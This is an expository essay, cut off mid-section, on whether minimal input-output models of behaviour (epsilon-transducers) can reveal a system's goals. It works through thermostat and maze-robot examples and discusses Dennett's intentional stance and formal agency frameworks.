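# Whether minimal input-output models of behaviour reveal an agent's goals

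## What an input-output model is, and what is asked of it

An input-output model describes how a system's outputs depend on its inputs and leaves out what happens in between. Engineers and scientists use such models when they cannot see a system's internal workings or prefer not to track them. Any system has many such models, some with parts that do nothing. Computational mechanics, a field that grew out of physics research on chaos and information, has a well-developed theory for identifying the smallest one that still predicts the outputs exactly. In AXRP's *Adam Shai and Paul Riechers on Computational Mechanics*, a podcast interview, the physicist Paul Riechers explains that the field's core question is what it means to predict the future as well as possible.

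Some systems with inputs and outputs, such as a person driving to work and perhaps a bacterium swimming towards sugar, seem to pursue a goal. Others, such as a doorbell, just follow a rule. Suppose an observer knows all of a system's behaviour and nothing else, and has reduced that behaviour to the smallest model that reproduces it exactly. Can the observer tell from the model whether the system has a goal, and if so, what it is? The answer depends on what the model contains and what would count as finding a goal in it.

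### Behaviour without the insides

At each time step, the system receives one input x from a finite list and gives one output y from another finite list. It may respond at random, so its input-output behaviour is the set of probabilities of every output sequence given every input sequence. Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, call this a channel, after the communication channels of information theory. They require it to cover every possible input sequence, including those the system's surroundings never supply.

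In a room that is always cold, a working thermostat and a heater with its switch jammed on give the same outputs, but they are different channels because they would respond differently to a hot reading. Barnett and Crutchfield make the same point with two random sequences of zeros and ones. Infinitely many channels turn one sequence into the other, so a system's effect on a single stream of inputs does not determine which channel it is.

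One more condition says that outputs cannot depend on later inputs. For the first n outputs,

Pr(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ x₂ x₃ …) = Pr(y₁ … yₙ | x₁ … xₙ).

Once the inputs up to step n are known, later inputs give no further information about the outputs up to that step. This is hard to doubt for a physical device running in real time, but it can fail when the steps are not moments in time, as it can when physicists read a row of magnetic spins from left to right as if it were a time series.

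The condition holds automatically if a behaviour is defined one step at a time, as McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) do in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*. They define a behaviour as a probability distribution for the next output, together with a rule that assigns a new behaviour to each pair of an input and a possible output. The new behaviour is what remains of the old one after that step. They call this object a transducer and prove that it carries the same information as the conditional probabilities over whole sequences. The definition does not refer to internal states, and it shows that a system with a past is, from the outside, simply a system with a certain behaviour left to run.

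### From histories to causal states

A complete table of these probabilities would never end, since the number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. The ε-transducer is a way of shrinking the table without losing anything. (The ε comes from the older ε-machine, which does the same job for processes that have no inputs.)

Take a history h, meaning everything the system has received and given out up to now. Two histories h and h′ are equivalent when

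Pr(future outputs | future inputs, h) = Pr(future outputs | future inputs, h′)

for every sequence of future inputs. Each class of equivalent histories is a causal state. Knowing the causal state is as good as knowing the whole history, because the only differences the grouping discards are ones that will never show in the outputs. In the step-by-step picture, a causal state is one of the distinct behaviours that the system can have left.

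This formula conditions on the future inputs, so the model does not have to predict them. It only has to predict the outputs correctly for whichever inputs come. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, point out that comparing histories over all possible inputs is part of the definition of the states, and does not mean that the system sees its future. If we compare histories only over the inputs that a particular environment would produce, the states change and the model generally gets simpler.

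With the states in place, the rest of the machine follows. For each pair of states i and j, each input x and each output y, there is a transition probability

T(j, y | i, x) = Pr(next state is j and output is y | present state is i and input is x).

The ε-transducer consists of the two lists of symbols, the causal states and these transition probabilities. Multiplying the transition probabilities along each path through the states, then adding the products, gives the exact probability of a whole output sequence under the original behaviour.

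The machine is unifilar, meaning that the present state, input and output together determine the next state. Two histories that lead to the same state give the same predictions for every future, including every future that begins with input x and output y, so they must still give the same predictions after that pair has occurred. An observer who knows the present state can therefore keep track of the state indefinitely by watching the inputs and outputs. Riechers explains the word "unifilar" as following a single thread through the states.

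### In what sense it is the smallest

Suppose a rival set of states, also computed from the past inputs and outputs, predicts as well as the causal states. If one rival state contained histories from two different causal states, its prediction for some future inputs would be a mixture of two different distributions. The mixture is more uncertain than the two distributions are on average, so the rival set would predict worse than the causal states, which contradicts the assumption. Each rival state must therefore sit wholly inside one causal state, with exceptions of probability zero. The rival set is then either the causal states under other names or a finer division whose extra distinctions don't improve prediction. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that the causal states are both minimal and unique.

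A machine that only has to produce the behaviour can be smaller than one whose state must be computable from the past. Barnett and Crutchfield give an example with two states that reads and outputs bits. In state A the machine copies its input, then stays in A or moves to B with equal chance. In state B it either copies the input and stays, or flips the input and moves to A, again with equal chance. An observer who knows that the machine was in A and sees a copied bit cannot tell which state it is in now. The observer can only assign probabilities to the two states. Infinitely many different assignments can arise, so the ε-transducer of this two-state machine has infinitely many states.

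Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025) find the same gap in *AI in a vat*, where they look for compact simulated worlds in which to test AI agents. They show that the ε-transducer is the smallest model whose state contains only information from the past. A model that allows negative "probabilities" can sometimes be smaller than even the smallest ordinary generator, but nobody can run it by drawing its states at random. "Minimal" therefore means minimal for predicting behaviour from outside, and the mechanism inside may have more parts than the model or fewer.

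### How much memory, and for which inputs

Counting states is a crude measure of size, since a machine may visit some of them hardly ever. Barnett and Crutchfield use the entropy of the states instead. Let X be a process that supplies the inputs, and let π_X(i) be the long-run probability that the ε-transducer is in state i when X drives it. The statistical complexity is

C_X = H[π_X] = −Σ π_X(i) log₂ π_X(i), with the sum over all states i.

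The entropy of the causal states measures, in bits, how much information about the past they hold on average. For the two-state machine whose state can't be followed, it is about 2.71 bits even though there are infinitely many causal states, because most of them are rare. Computing the entropy from the two hidden states instead would give 1 bit, which underestimates the memory that prediction requires.

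The subscript X marks the input process, which matters because the inputs determine how the machine moves between states. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples outputs a 1 only when the present input and the previous one are both 0, so its causal state is the previous input. If all the inputs are 1s, the state never changes and C_X is 0 bits; if the inputs are fair coin flips, C_X is 1 bit. To get a single number for the channel, one can take the largest C_X over all input processes (strictly, the supremum).

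Kechrimparis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *How Quantum Agents Can Change Which Strategies Are More Complex*, interpret C_X as the least information about its past inputs and outputs that an agent must store to carry out a strategy. Their opening example is an agent that watches a coin and announces at each flip whether the result matches the one two flips earlier. It needs two bits, one for each of the last two results. They also show that the complexity ranking of two strategies can reverse when the agent's memory is quantum instead of classical. A claim that one behaviour is more complex than another is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the inputs and the kind of memory.

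### A thermostat with a superfluous bit

A thermostat with a slight memory illustrates all of this. Thermostats have long been used as examples in arguments about goals, largely because of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. This one reads the temperature as cold, ok or hot. It turns the heater on when the reading is cold, turns it off when the reading is hot, and keeps its last setting when the reading is ok.

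Suppose the device also contains a bit that flips at every step and affects nothing else. It then has four internal states: on-even, on-odd, off-even and off-odd. Rosas and colleagues describe the standard way to reduce the number of states in such a machine, called bisimulation. Two states may merge if, for every input, they give each output and move into each merged group with the same probabilities.

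On-even and on-odd pass. Both answer cold with on, ok with on and hot with off. After cold or ok, both land somewhere in the on pair, and after hot both land somewhere in the off pair; they differ only in the parity, which the merging ignores. Off-even and off-odd pass in the same way. The on pair and the off pair cannot merge with each other, because they respond differently to ok. Two states remain:

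| Last setting | Reading | New setting and next state |
|---|---|---|
| on | cold | on |
| on | ok | on |
| on | hot | off |
| off | cold | on |
| off | ok | off |
| off | hot | off |

These are the causal states, because all histories that end with the heater on lead to the same predictions, as do all histories that end with it off. Every transition in the table has probability 1, so the model is unifilar. An observer can tell the state from the last output. An observer who sees only the readings has to go back to the most recent cold or hot, which can be arbitrarily far back because a run of ok readings can be any length.

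The model's memory, C_X, depends on how often each reading occurs. Suppose the three readings are equally likely and independent from step to step, and let p be the long-run share of steps after which the heater is on. The heater is on after a step if the reading was cold (probability 1/3), or if the reading was ok (probability 1/3) and the heater was already on. So p = 1/3 + p/3, which gives p = 1/2 and a C_X of 1 bit. If the reading is always cold, p is 1 and C_X is 0. If cold is three times as common as hot, p is 3/4 and C_X is about 0.81 bits, however common ok is. If an observer is as likely to look at an odd step as at an even one, the device that still has its parity bit stores one bit more than it needs, which makes 2 bits when the readings are equally likely and 1 bit when the reading is always cold.

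Sometimes, though, the minimal model has to track parity. One of Barnett and Crutchfield's channels alternates between copying its input and flipping it. The parity of the step affects the outputs, so it is the causal state, and C_X is 1 bit whatever the inputs are. A piece of memory belongs in the minimal model if and only if it ever affects an output.

### Two conventions that change the counts

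Authors differ on whether an output may depend on the input of the same step. Barnett and Crutchfield allow it, and the thermostat table is an example, since the reading comes first in each step and the setting depends on it. McGregor and colleagues put the output before the input in each step, so an output can depend only on earlier inputs. Baltieri and colleagues shift the labels by one, so that the observation at step t is the input for the action at step t + 1.

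The choice of order is mostly bookkeeping, but it can change the number of states. The thermostat that keeps its last setting has two states under either order. A thermostat that responds to cold with on and to everything else with off has one causal state if its setting can respond to the current reading, because it needs no memory. If the setting has to come before the reading, the same thermostat has two states, because it must store its response until the next step. Any claim that a behaviour has only one state therefore needs to come with the convention used.

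The other difference concerns stationarity, the assumption that the statistics of the behaviour do not change over time. Barnett and Crutchfield assume it, with histories that extend infinitely into the past, and C_X relies on it because the formula needs a stable long-run distribution over states. Rosas and colleagues start time at zero and let the transition probabilities vary. McGregor and colleagues do not assume stationarity and remark that it is unclear what form it would take in their framework. A new thermostat has no last setting to keep, so the maker has to stipulate one, but this stops mattering after the first cold or hot reading. Whether to assume stationarity matters more for a device that wears out or learns, because the device may never settle into a long-run distribution.

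### Policies, rewards and optimality

Nothing so far mentions goals, which are usually introduced by connecting the system to an environment. The environment is also an input-output system, which takes actions and returns observations. The system's outputs are now regarded as actions, and its behaviour is a policy. A policy is reactive if, like the forgetful thermostat's, its action depends only on the present observation. Baltieri and colleagues warn against confusing the model of an environment with the model of a policy, even when both come from the same record of actions and observations. In one of their examples, the environment has a hidden bit. One action holds the bit fixed, the other resets it at random, and the observations indicate its value unreliably. The environment has infinitely many causal states because the bit could be held for any length of time, whereas a controller with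 three memory states that never holds it for long has finitely many.

A reward function assigns numbers to states, actions or whole histories according to how desirable they are. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected total reward, usually with later rewards counting for less. McGregor and colleagues replace the reward function with a simpler success signal, which the environment sends out but the policy does not receive. Under their definition, a policy is optimal if it maximises the probability that success occurs at least once. They call an environment together with its success signal a teleo-environment. Under both definitions, a policy is optimal only relative to an environment and a goal.

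In a simple model of a house, the temperature is cold, ok or hot. It rises one level per step while the heater is on, until it reaches hot, and falls one level per step while the heater is off, until it reaches cold. Each ok reading earns one point. Since the temperature always leaves ok on the next step, no policy can average more than one point every two steps in the long run. The thermostat that keeps its last setting achieves this by cycling through cold, ok, hot and ok, and the forgetful thermostat achieves it by alternating between cold and ok. The two policies are therefore optimal for the same reward, although they have different ε-transducers. If a small penalty is added for each change of the heater's setting, the thermostat that keeps its last setting scores higher, because it switches the heater only every second step, while the forgetful one switches it at every step.

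### Three questions that are easy to run together

The conclusion that the thermostat wants ok readings and dislikes wear on its switch combines several claims, and behaviour may provide much more evidence about some of them than about others.

Does the system pursue a goal, or does it only follow a fixed rule? The thermostat example suggests that it may do both, since its six-line table is a fixed rule and also the best possible policy for a certain reward in a certain house. Some researchers start from predefined classes of agents and non-agents and devise procedures to sort behaviours into them. McGregor and colleagues doubt that such procedures can distinguish the two, even in principle.

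Even someone who grants that the thermostat has a goal may not know whether that goal is ok readings, few switches, a mixture of both, or something else that leads to the same settings. Machine learning researchers use inverse reinforcement learning to infer a reward function from behaviour. They usually assume that the environment is known, which is a substantial assumption for a thermostat in an unfamiliar house.

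A thermostat's ε-transducer does not show whether the device computes with a goal inside. One manufacturer could build the thermostat from a temperature switch and a latch. Another could use a chip that stores a model of the house and a score for each outcome, works out the consequences of on and off, and picks the better. If their settings always agree, the two devices are the same channel, and by construction they have the same ε-transducer. Some earlier work on treating systems as agents examines the internal state to see whether it can serve as a set of beliefs that updates as it should, but McGregor and colleagues deliberately leave the internal state out.

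An answer to one of these questions does not necessarily answer the others. A lookup table copied from the chip's decisions would behave as if it had the chip's goal, even though it stores no score. A chip that had the score but modelled its own switch as disconnected might leave the heater on permanently, which would look from outside like a jammed switch.

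## What the minimal model shows by itself

On the structural view, we should look for a system's goal in the minimal model itself. One advantage of this view is that an observer can build an ε-transducer without a theory of what the system is for, and so without guessing at a reward or an environment, or deciding beforehand how likely the system is to be an agent. Another is that the result is unique, so two observers who know the same behaviour end up with the same machine, even if one is sure that the system wants something and the other is sure that it doesn't.

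The machine also includes all the behavioural evidence. Barnett and Crutchfield prove that it reproduces the channel's probabilities exactly, and the channel covers every possible sequence of inputs. People often take persistence as the mark of a goal. For example, a dog goes round if someone blocks the way to its bowl. A blocked path is an input, so the machine includes the dog's response to it, even if nobody ever blocks the path.

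Any test for goals that uses only a system's behaviour can be applied using the system's ε-transducer and its present state. An observer who knows both can calculate every probability in the behaviour, give these to the test and get the same verdict, such as "goal" or "no goal". Two systems with the same ε-transducer in the same state must therefore get the same verdict, and if a test fails, minimising the model is not the cause.

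This guarantee is limited because it leaves the function unspecified. The verdict might depend on the machine in a very complicated way, or the best test might also need something the machine does not contain, such as a description of the environment. A bolder and more interesting version of the structural view is that the states and their connections would look different in a system that pursues a goal, but a few small machines cast doubt on this.

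### What the number of states measures

A robot stands in a corridor with a charger at the right-hand end. At each step its sensor reports clear or blocked, obstacles give way when the robot pushes them, and every step away from the charger loses the robot a point. The robot's best policy is to step right whatever the sensor reports. All histories lead to the same prediction, that the robot will always step right, so the policy has one causal state and a C_X of 0 bits. A motorised wheel that can only turn right has the same ε-transducer if it receives the same two readings and ignores them.

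A behaviour with only one causal state can still be complex. Barnett and Crutchfield's memoryless channels all have one causal state. They include a channel that copies its input and another that ignores its input and flips a fair coin. A chess program also has one causal state if it receives the complete position at each turn, chooses its move from that alone, and can respond within the same step. Its table of responses would be far too long to write out, but it would need no memory of earlier turns.

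A robot in a T-shaped maze sees a cue near the entrance, left or right, showing which side the reward is on. It sees no other cue until it has turned at the junction. Its steering is always set left or right, but the corridor walls keep it going straight until the junction. If the two cues are equally likely, a robot without memory turns correctly only half the time. The best policy is to steer to the side the cue indicates and keep that setting until the next cue. This takes two causal states, one for each possible last cue.

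A latch that repeats the last cue has the same two states and transitions as the robot. So does the thermostat that keeps its last setting. Its six-line table becomes the robot's if we rename cold to "left cue", hot to "right cue", ok to "no cue", on to "left" and off to "right".

The Odd NOT Channel, one of Barnett and Crutchfield's examples, has two states as well. It reads a stream of bits and keeps track of whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even or odd. If the number is even, the channel copies the next bit, and if it is odd, it flips the next bit:

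| Count of 1s since the last 0 | Input | Output | New count |
|---|---|---|---|
| even | 0 | 0 | even |
| even | 1 | 1 | odd |
| odd | 0 | 1 | even |
| odd | 1 | 0 | even |

With fair coin flips as inputs, the count is odd a third of the time and C_X is about 0.92 bits. With inputs that alternate between 0 and 1, C_X reaches its maximum of 1 bit, which is also the maximum for the robot in the maze. This channel has no evident purpose, though someone could invent one.

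A system can have memory without responding to its inputs. Barnett and Crutchfield's All-is-Golden Channel ignores its inputs and outputs random bits, except that it never produces two 0s in a row. It has to store its last output, so it has two states and a C_X of about 0.92 bits whatever the inputs are. A clock that counts to twelve and goes back to one when someone presses a button has twelve states.

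| System | What its causal state records | Causal states | Largest C_X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot that always steps right, or wheel that only turns right | nothing | 1 | 0 bits |
| Robot in the maze, latch, or thermostat that keeps its last setting | last cue (or last decisive reading) | 2 | 1 bit |
| Odd NOT Channel | whether the count of 1s is odd | 2 | 1 bit |
| All-is-Golden Channel | last output | 2 | 0.92 bits |
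| Clock with a reset button | the hour | 12 | 3.58 bits |

The number of states depends on how much memory a behaviour requires. Some goals require a lot of memory and others none, and plenty of behaviour with no obvious goal requires more than either robot's behaviour does.

A more sophisticated structural measure than the number of states would not help. The maze robot and the latch differ only in the names of their inputs and outputs, so any measure that ignores names must give the same result for both. Turning left in a maze is different from a latch reading "left", but the difference comes from the maze, which is part of the environment and not of the ε-transducer. The corridor robot and the wheel can share even their names. A defender of the structural view could consistently say that the robot has no more of a goal than the wheel, but that leaves out the charger at the end of the corridor,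 which was the reason for talking about a goal.

### A planner, a table and a network

An engineer could build the maze robot in several ways. One version is a planner that stores a map of the maze, the last cue and a score for finding the reward, then simulates both turns and picks the better one. Another is a lookup table with six lines. A third is a neural network that carries a few hundred numbers from one step to the next and has been trained until it steers correctly for every sequence of cues. If the three versions always steer alike, they share one two-state ε-transducer, just as the thermostat with a latch and the one with a chip share theirs.

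The planner's map and score never change, so they do not distinguish one history from another. They affect the minimal model only by helping to fix its transition probabilities. The planner's simulated turns happen between an input and the next output, where the model has no states. The network's numbers may differ after different histories, but any two sets of numbers that lead to the same steering for all later inputs belong to the same causal state. In every version, the model's states record only the last cue.

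Even that record can be interpreted in several ways. In the planner it may serve as a belief that the reward is on the left. In a simpler robot it may work as an instruction to go left, and in the latch it is only the position of a spring. The ε-transducer has one bit in each case, with nothing to indicate which of these roles the bit plays.

A goal that can change does add states to the minimal model. Suppose one signal tells the robot to head away from the cued side until another signal cancels the instruction. The robot now needs four causal states, because it has to store one bit for the last cue and one for whether to follow it. A latch with a reversing switch has the same four states, so an observer who calls the second bit the robot's goal would also have to call the switch's setting a goal.

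Rosas and colleagues prove a general result behind these examples. If the state of any model contains only information from the past, merging all equivalent states by bisimulation gives the ε-transducer. They study models of the world that an agent acts in, but the theorem is about channels, so it also holds when the channel is the agent.

The result covers models whose states are beliefs. Suppose each cue in the maze is correct nine times out of ten, independently of the others, and the robot sees many cues. It steers to the side with more cues so far, going left on a tie. A planner might store the probability that the reward is on the left. If both sides are equally likely at the start, a lead of n left cues gives odds of 9ⁿ to 1. A mechanical counter might store n. The planner's probabilities and the counter's positions correspond one to one, and no two values of n can merge into one state,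 because some later run of cues would make the robot steer differently depending on which value it started from. The planner and the counter therefore have the same ε-transducer, this time with infinitely many states, even though one stores a belief and the other a tally.

Rosas and colleagues also find a trade-off between efficiency and interpretability. A linear projection can always reduce their models with negative "probabilities" to the smallest possible number of states, but those states are opaque because nobody can sample them. The ε-transducer needs more memory, but it marks the limit of what an agent could learn about its world in real time. They also study models that can run backwards to trace a bad outcome to its origins, though not every model can be reversed. They conclude that no single model is best for every purpose.

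A minimal model may be poorly suited to finding a system's goal. The planner is a wasteful model of the maze robot, but it is the only one of the three versions in which a reader could look up the score. The ε-transducer cannot show whether a real system contains anything like that score, because it leaves out the system's inner mechanism by design.

### Any process divides into two "agents"

A larger model might reveal a goal that the smallest one doesn't, but every behaviour has infinitely many larger models that are also exact. Adding a counter that runs through any number of values and affects nothing else gives another one. Some of these models will contain a part that looks like an agent.

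Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues (2026), in *Beliefs in Feedback*, prove how little such a part need mean. Take any two streams of symbols, x and y, with any joint probabilities whatever. There are always two transducers, each taking the other's output as its input, that together produce exactly those streams. The proof rests on a form of the chain rule of probability. If x comes first in each step, then

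Pr(x₁ y₁ … xₙ yₙ) = Π Pr(x_t | all earlier x and y) · Pr(y_t | all earlier x and y, and x_t),

with the product over t from 1 to n. The factors for x define a machine that takes in y and gives out x, and the factors for y define a machine that does the reverse. Each machine may have to remember the whole history, but nothing in the theorem forbids that.

The streams could be the daily weather, wet or dry, in two towns. The theorem then gives one "agent" that observes the second town's weather and responds with the first's, and another that does the reverse. This wouldn't be evidence that either town has a goal. Ehrlich and colleagues also note that a process may have several divisions into "agents". The division depends on which stream comes first in each step, and if some histories never occur, the joint probabilities don't determine how the "agents" would respond to them.

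The most promising reply on behalf of the structural view is that some divisions are better than others. An observer who wants to predict two coupled machines must track a belief, meaning a probability for each of their possible hidden states. Ehrlich and colleagues show that if the beliefs about the two machines start out independent, they stay independent, so the observer can store a separate belief for each machine instead of a probability for every combination of their states. For five machines that pass messages round a circle, the separate beliefs take 40 numbers, while the general description takes 59,048.

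They also trained transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on streams from machines of this kind. With two machines, a linear readout recovered the belief about each from the network's internal activity almost perfectly (R² of at least 0.992). Overwriting the belief about one machine shifted the network's predictions about 98% of the way to what the new belief implied. The experiments used small transformers and artificial data, so it is unclear how well these results apply to large models.

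A division that saves this much is fair evidence that a process has loosely connected parts, but not that the parts have goals. Ehrlich and colleagues represent an agent by its inputs, outputs, memory states, transition probabilities and starting distribution, with no reward. The saving also depends on what the observer records. In another of their experiments, an observer who saw both machines' outputs needed a belief with 8 dimensions. Hiding either machine's outputs raised this to about 22, because the beliefs about the two machines became entangled.

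The formalism also treats agents and environments alike. Barnett and Crutchfield propose representing the cycle of perception and action as two ε-transducers, each taking the other's output as its input. For the thermostat and its house, this gives one machine that turns temperatures into heater settings and another that turns heater settings into temperatures. The formalism doesn't mark the thermostat as the one with the goal. If we chose the machine with more causal states, we would pick the house, which has three (cold, ok and hot) while the thermostat has two.

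Barnett and Crutchfield suggest that when data don't specify which symbols are inputs, the analyst can build an ε-transducer for every possible split into inputs and outputs, then choose among them by parsimony or prior knowledge. The analyst therefore chooses the agent's boundary before asking about its goal.

### Memory as the cost of a strategy

Physicists who work on adaptive agents use the ε-transducer for a different purpose, and it suits that purpose well. Kechrimparis and colleagues measure a strategy's complexity by the least memory it requires. They start from the observation that an agent often has to react to earlier events to achieve a desired outcome, such as winning at blackjack.

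The desired outcome appears only in the paper's opening paragraph. The formal definition of an agent consists of the inputs it can recognise, the actions it can perform, its memory states, a rule that assigns each history to a memory state, and a policy. Two agents with opposite aims count as equally complex if they need the same amount of memory. For example, a robot that follows the last cue is as complex as one that always turns away from it.

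How much memory a strategy requires can depend on whether the agent is classical or quantum, so the ε-transducer alone does not determine it. Kechrimparis and colleagues derive a lower bound that holds for any agent, whatever its physics. The bound is the channel excess entropy, which extends to input-output systems a measure of how much information a process's past shares with its future. Even the best classical agent may have to store more than this, and a quantum agent can sometimes store less than the classical one. Which of two strategies is more complex can also depend on the kind of agent. Even with a single strategy, one input stream may be more demanding for a classical agent and another for a quantum agent.

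Sundar and Elliott (2026), in *Dimension Reduction for Quantum Adaptive Agents*, take a strategy as given and look for a smaller physical memory that carries it out approximately. They feed a quantum agent a reference stream of inputs, keep the part of its memory that this stream uses most, and adjust the result to make it a valid quantum device again. For a clock that inputs can reset, the classical models in their search needed at least eleven states to match the accuracy of a four-dimensional quantum memory.

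An approximate model merges histories whose predictions are similar but not identical, so someone has to decide which differences are small enough to ignore. The exact ε-transducer avoids this choice. Sundar and Elliott base the decision on the reference stream. Their reduced agent still accepts any inputs, but it is most faithful on those that appear often in the stream. Another way to decide is to specify what the predictions are for.

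### Adding a utility from outside

*Reconstruction of Epsilon-Machines in Predictive Frameworks and Decisional States* (Brodu, 2009) does this with a utility function that the user supplies. The setting is simpler than a channel. The user watches a system, predicts what it will do next and acts on the prediction. In Brodu's example the system is the weather, and the user must decide whether to leave equipment outdoors. Leaving it outdoors has a utility of 1 if the sun shines and −2 if it rains. Keeping it indoors has a utility of −1 if the sun shines, because the user has missed an opportunity, and 0 if it rains.

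Let p be the probability of sun, given the history so far. Leaving the equipment outdoors has an expected utility of p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2, and keeping it indoors has an expected utility of −p. Leaving it outdoors is better when p is above 1/2.

Brodu puts two histories into the same decisional state if they have the same best prediction and the same expected utility from acting on it. A 60% chance of sun and a 20% chance both give a best expected utility of −0.2, but they lead to opposite decisions, so they belong to different decisional states. A 60% chance and a 90% chance both favour outdoors, but they also belong to different states because the expected utility at 90% is 0.7. In this small example, the decisional states don't merge any of the causal states.

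Suppose that it may also snow, and that snow affects utility exactly as rain does. After one history the forecast is 60% sun and 40% rain, and after another it is 60% sun and 40% snow. These histories are in different causal states because their predictions differ, but they are in the same decisional state. Histories in the same causal state are always in the same decisional state, because they have the same predictions and therefore the same expected utilities and best decision. Decisional states are therefore groups of one or more causal states.

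The grouping depends on the user's goal. A skier would supply different numbers and would want rain and snow kept apart, even though the weather would be the same. Brodu treats this separation as an advantage of the method, since the causal states describe the system and the utility describes what the user cares about. But because the user supplies the utility, the method cannot discover it.

Brodu also assumes that decisions do not change the system. This holds for carrying equipment indoors, which does not affect the weather, but not for giving a patient a drug, which changes the patient. For cases where the assumption fails, Brodu suggests approximations or a different framework. It also fails for a thermostat, because every heater setting affects the next reading.

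An observer may still be able to learn something about what an agent wants from the differences it disregards. The user who carries the equipment in and out is also a system with behaviour, and the ε-transducer of that behaviour will ignore any difference in the weather that never affects the user's decisions. If rain and snow are equally good guides to later weather, the user will treat them alike, but the skier will not. However, to infer what each of them wants, the observer would also need a model of the weather and a list of utilities to compare, and the user's ε-transducer contains neither.

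## Goals as an optional second description

To find out what the owner of the weather equipment wants, an observer would have to add a model of the weather and a list of utilities to the owner's ε-transducer. On the as-if view, anyone may make an addition like this to any system, giving an optional second description of the same behaviour in terms of what the system wants and believes. The philosopher Daniel Dennett developed the best-known version of this view, and researchers have since formalised part of it mathematically.

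### Three stances

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we work out what the thing is made of and apply the laws of physics, as a cook does roughly when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner too long. From the design stance, we ignore the materials and assume that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its setting, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. That prediction fails if someone pumps the clock full of liquid helium, and then only the physical stance can predict what the clock will do.

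From the intentional stance, we treat a system as a rational agent. We work out what it ought to believe and want, given its situation and purpose, and predict that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. By default, Dennett assumes that a system believes all the truths that bear on its interests and that its experience has made available. For people, he adds basic desires such as survival, food and comfort. A false belief or a harmful desire needs a special explanation.

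Someone playing against a chess computer can predict that it will not take a knight if doing so would lose it a rook. Even when this reasoning does not identify one move, it may leave only half a dozen worth considering. The stance also works, less impressively, on a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "believes" that the room has reached the temperature it "wants".

For Dennett, a believer is any system whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts reliably and in quantity. He does not try to separate true believers from things we merely find it handy to treat as believers. This definition seems to include everything. He imagines someone claiming that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The claim correctly predicts that the lectern will stay put, but Dennett replies that the stance gives us no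 predictive power we did not already have. We knew the lectern would do nothing, and we made up the beliefs and desires to match.

A thermostat might have half a dozen beliefs, and even those are vague. The same mechanism, connected to different equipment, could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so nothing inside it ties its "too cold" to temperature. Dennett then imagines improving the device. It gets an eye to spot shivering people, an ear to hear them say how cold they are, enough geography to work out that Winnipeg is cold in December, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do equally well. Eventually only one interpretation is practical, though Dennett says the structure never dictates one in principle. If he is right, machines with two or three causal states are the worst place to look for a definite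 goal, because they would fit so many different surroundings.

### How much depends on the observer

An engineer who understands a thermostat's mechanism doesn't need to mention its beliefs. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised a difficulty by imagining Martians who understood us just as well and could predict everything we do from physics alone. If having beliefs and desires means being predictable from the intentional stance, we would apparently count as believers to each other but not to the Martians. Whether we had goals would then depend on the observer, and in particular on what the observer didn't know about us.

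Dennett replies that observers are free to adopt the stance or not, but that how well it would work is an objective fact. The Martians could predict the exact finger movements of a stockbroker who phones in an order for 500 shares, but they would miss something if they did not see that countless other movements, or a different broker, would have had the same effect on the market. He also imagines a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling. The Earthling overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, talking to someone who will be home within the hour with the boss and a bottle of wine, and predicts that a car will arrive carrying two people and a bottle. The Martian can predict this too, but only by calculating the path of every vehicle on the way.

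An observer who has a system's complete ε-transducer can already calculate the probability of every output after every history, so attributing a goal to the system cannot make the predictions more accurate. It can only make them shorter to state or easier to work out. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991) bases its account of what makes a pattern real on savings of this kind.

Dennett's simplest example is a picture of 900 dots in alternating blocks of ten black and ten white, with some of the dots changed at random. Sending the picture dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the blocks with a list of exceptions takes fewer, unless there are so many exceptions that listing them cancels the saving. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, even if no one has thought of that description.

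Dennett extends his argument from patterns of dots to goals using the Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to a single fixed rule. In principle, a computer could be built from patterns in the grid, using about 10¹³ cells, and programmed to play chess. An observer who knows the rule can predict every cell perfectly, but would have to follow trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps. Another observer could work out White's best move and predict that it will be played. That prediction is riskier, because the program may play badly or stray debris may break the machine, but it takes far less work. The pattern does not depend on anyone's ignorance of the rule, since the grid's physics is fully known.

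Two different patterns in the same behaviour can be equally real. Dennett imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who bet on what a third person, Ella, will do. They agree about most of her beliefs and desires, but sometimes they bet differently, for instance on whether she will order steak or lobster. Each wins some bets, treats the losses as noise and makes money overall. Dennett accepts that there may be no deeper fact about which of them has described Ella's real beliefs. He calls his position mild realism, in contrast to Jerry Fodor's view that beliefs are real only if they correspond to structures in the brain.

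Knowing Ella's behaviour exactly would not necessarily settle the question of goals. Dennett mentions a case in which two people agree completely about what a machine will do and still disagree about which of its outputs are errors. A thermostat that turns the heater on at one hot reading in a hundred could be a good thermostat with a fault, or a device that does exactly what it should for some unusual purpose. Its ε-transducer includes the one-in-a-hundred rate but is consistent with both interpretations.

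One can also accept goals for animals and refuse them for thermostats. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a "unity condition". An animal seeks food in many ways and in response to many sensory inputs. The description "it wants food" unites these episodes, whereas a physiological account is unlikely to reveal anything that they share with each other and not with the rest of the animal's behaviour. By this standard the thermostat's goal looks dispensable, because its six-line table already covers every case.

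### Success at least once

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, give a mathematical version of the as-if view, with proofs in the companion paper that introduced their transducers. They ask what it means to treat a system as if it were an agent, and leave open whether a true agent would need something more. They imagine a theorist studying a robot that someone else built for an unknown purpose. The theorist knows the robot's complete policy and asks which goals, if any, its actions would best achieve. McGregor and colleagues stress that an explanation by mechanism and one by goals and beliefs can both apply to the same behaviour without competing.

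As transducers, the policy and the teleo-environment (the environment with its success signal) run in opposite directions:

policy: readings → actions

teleo-environment: actions → readings × {success, nothing}

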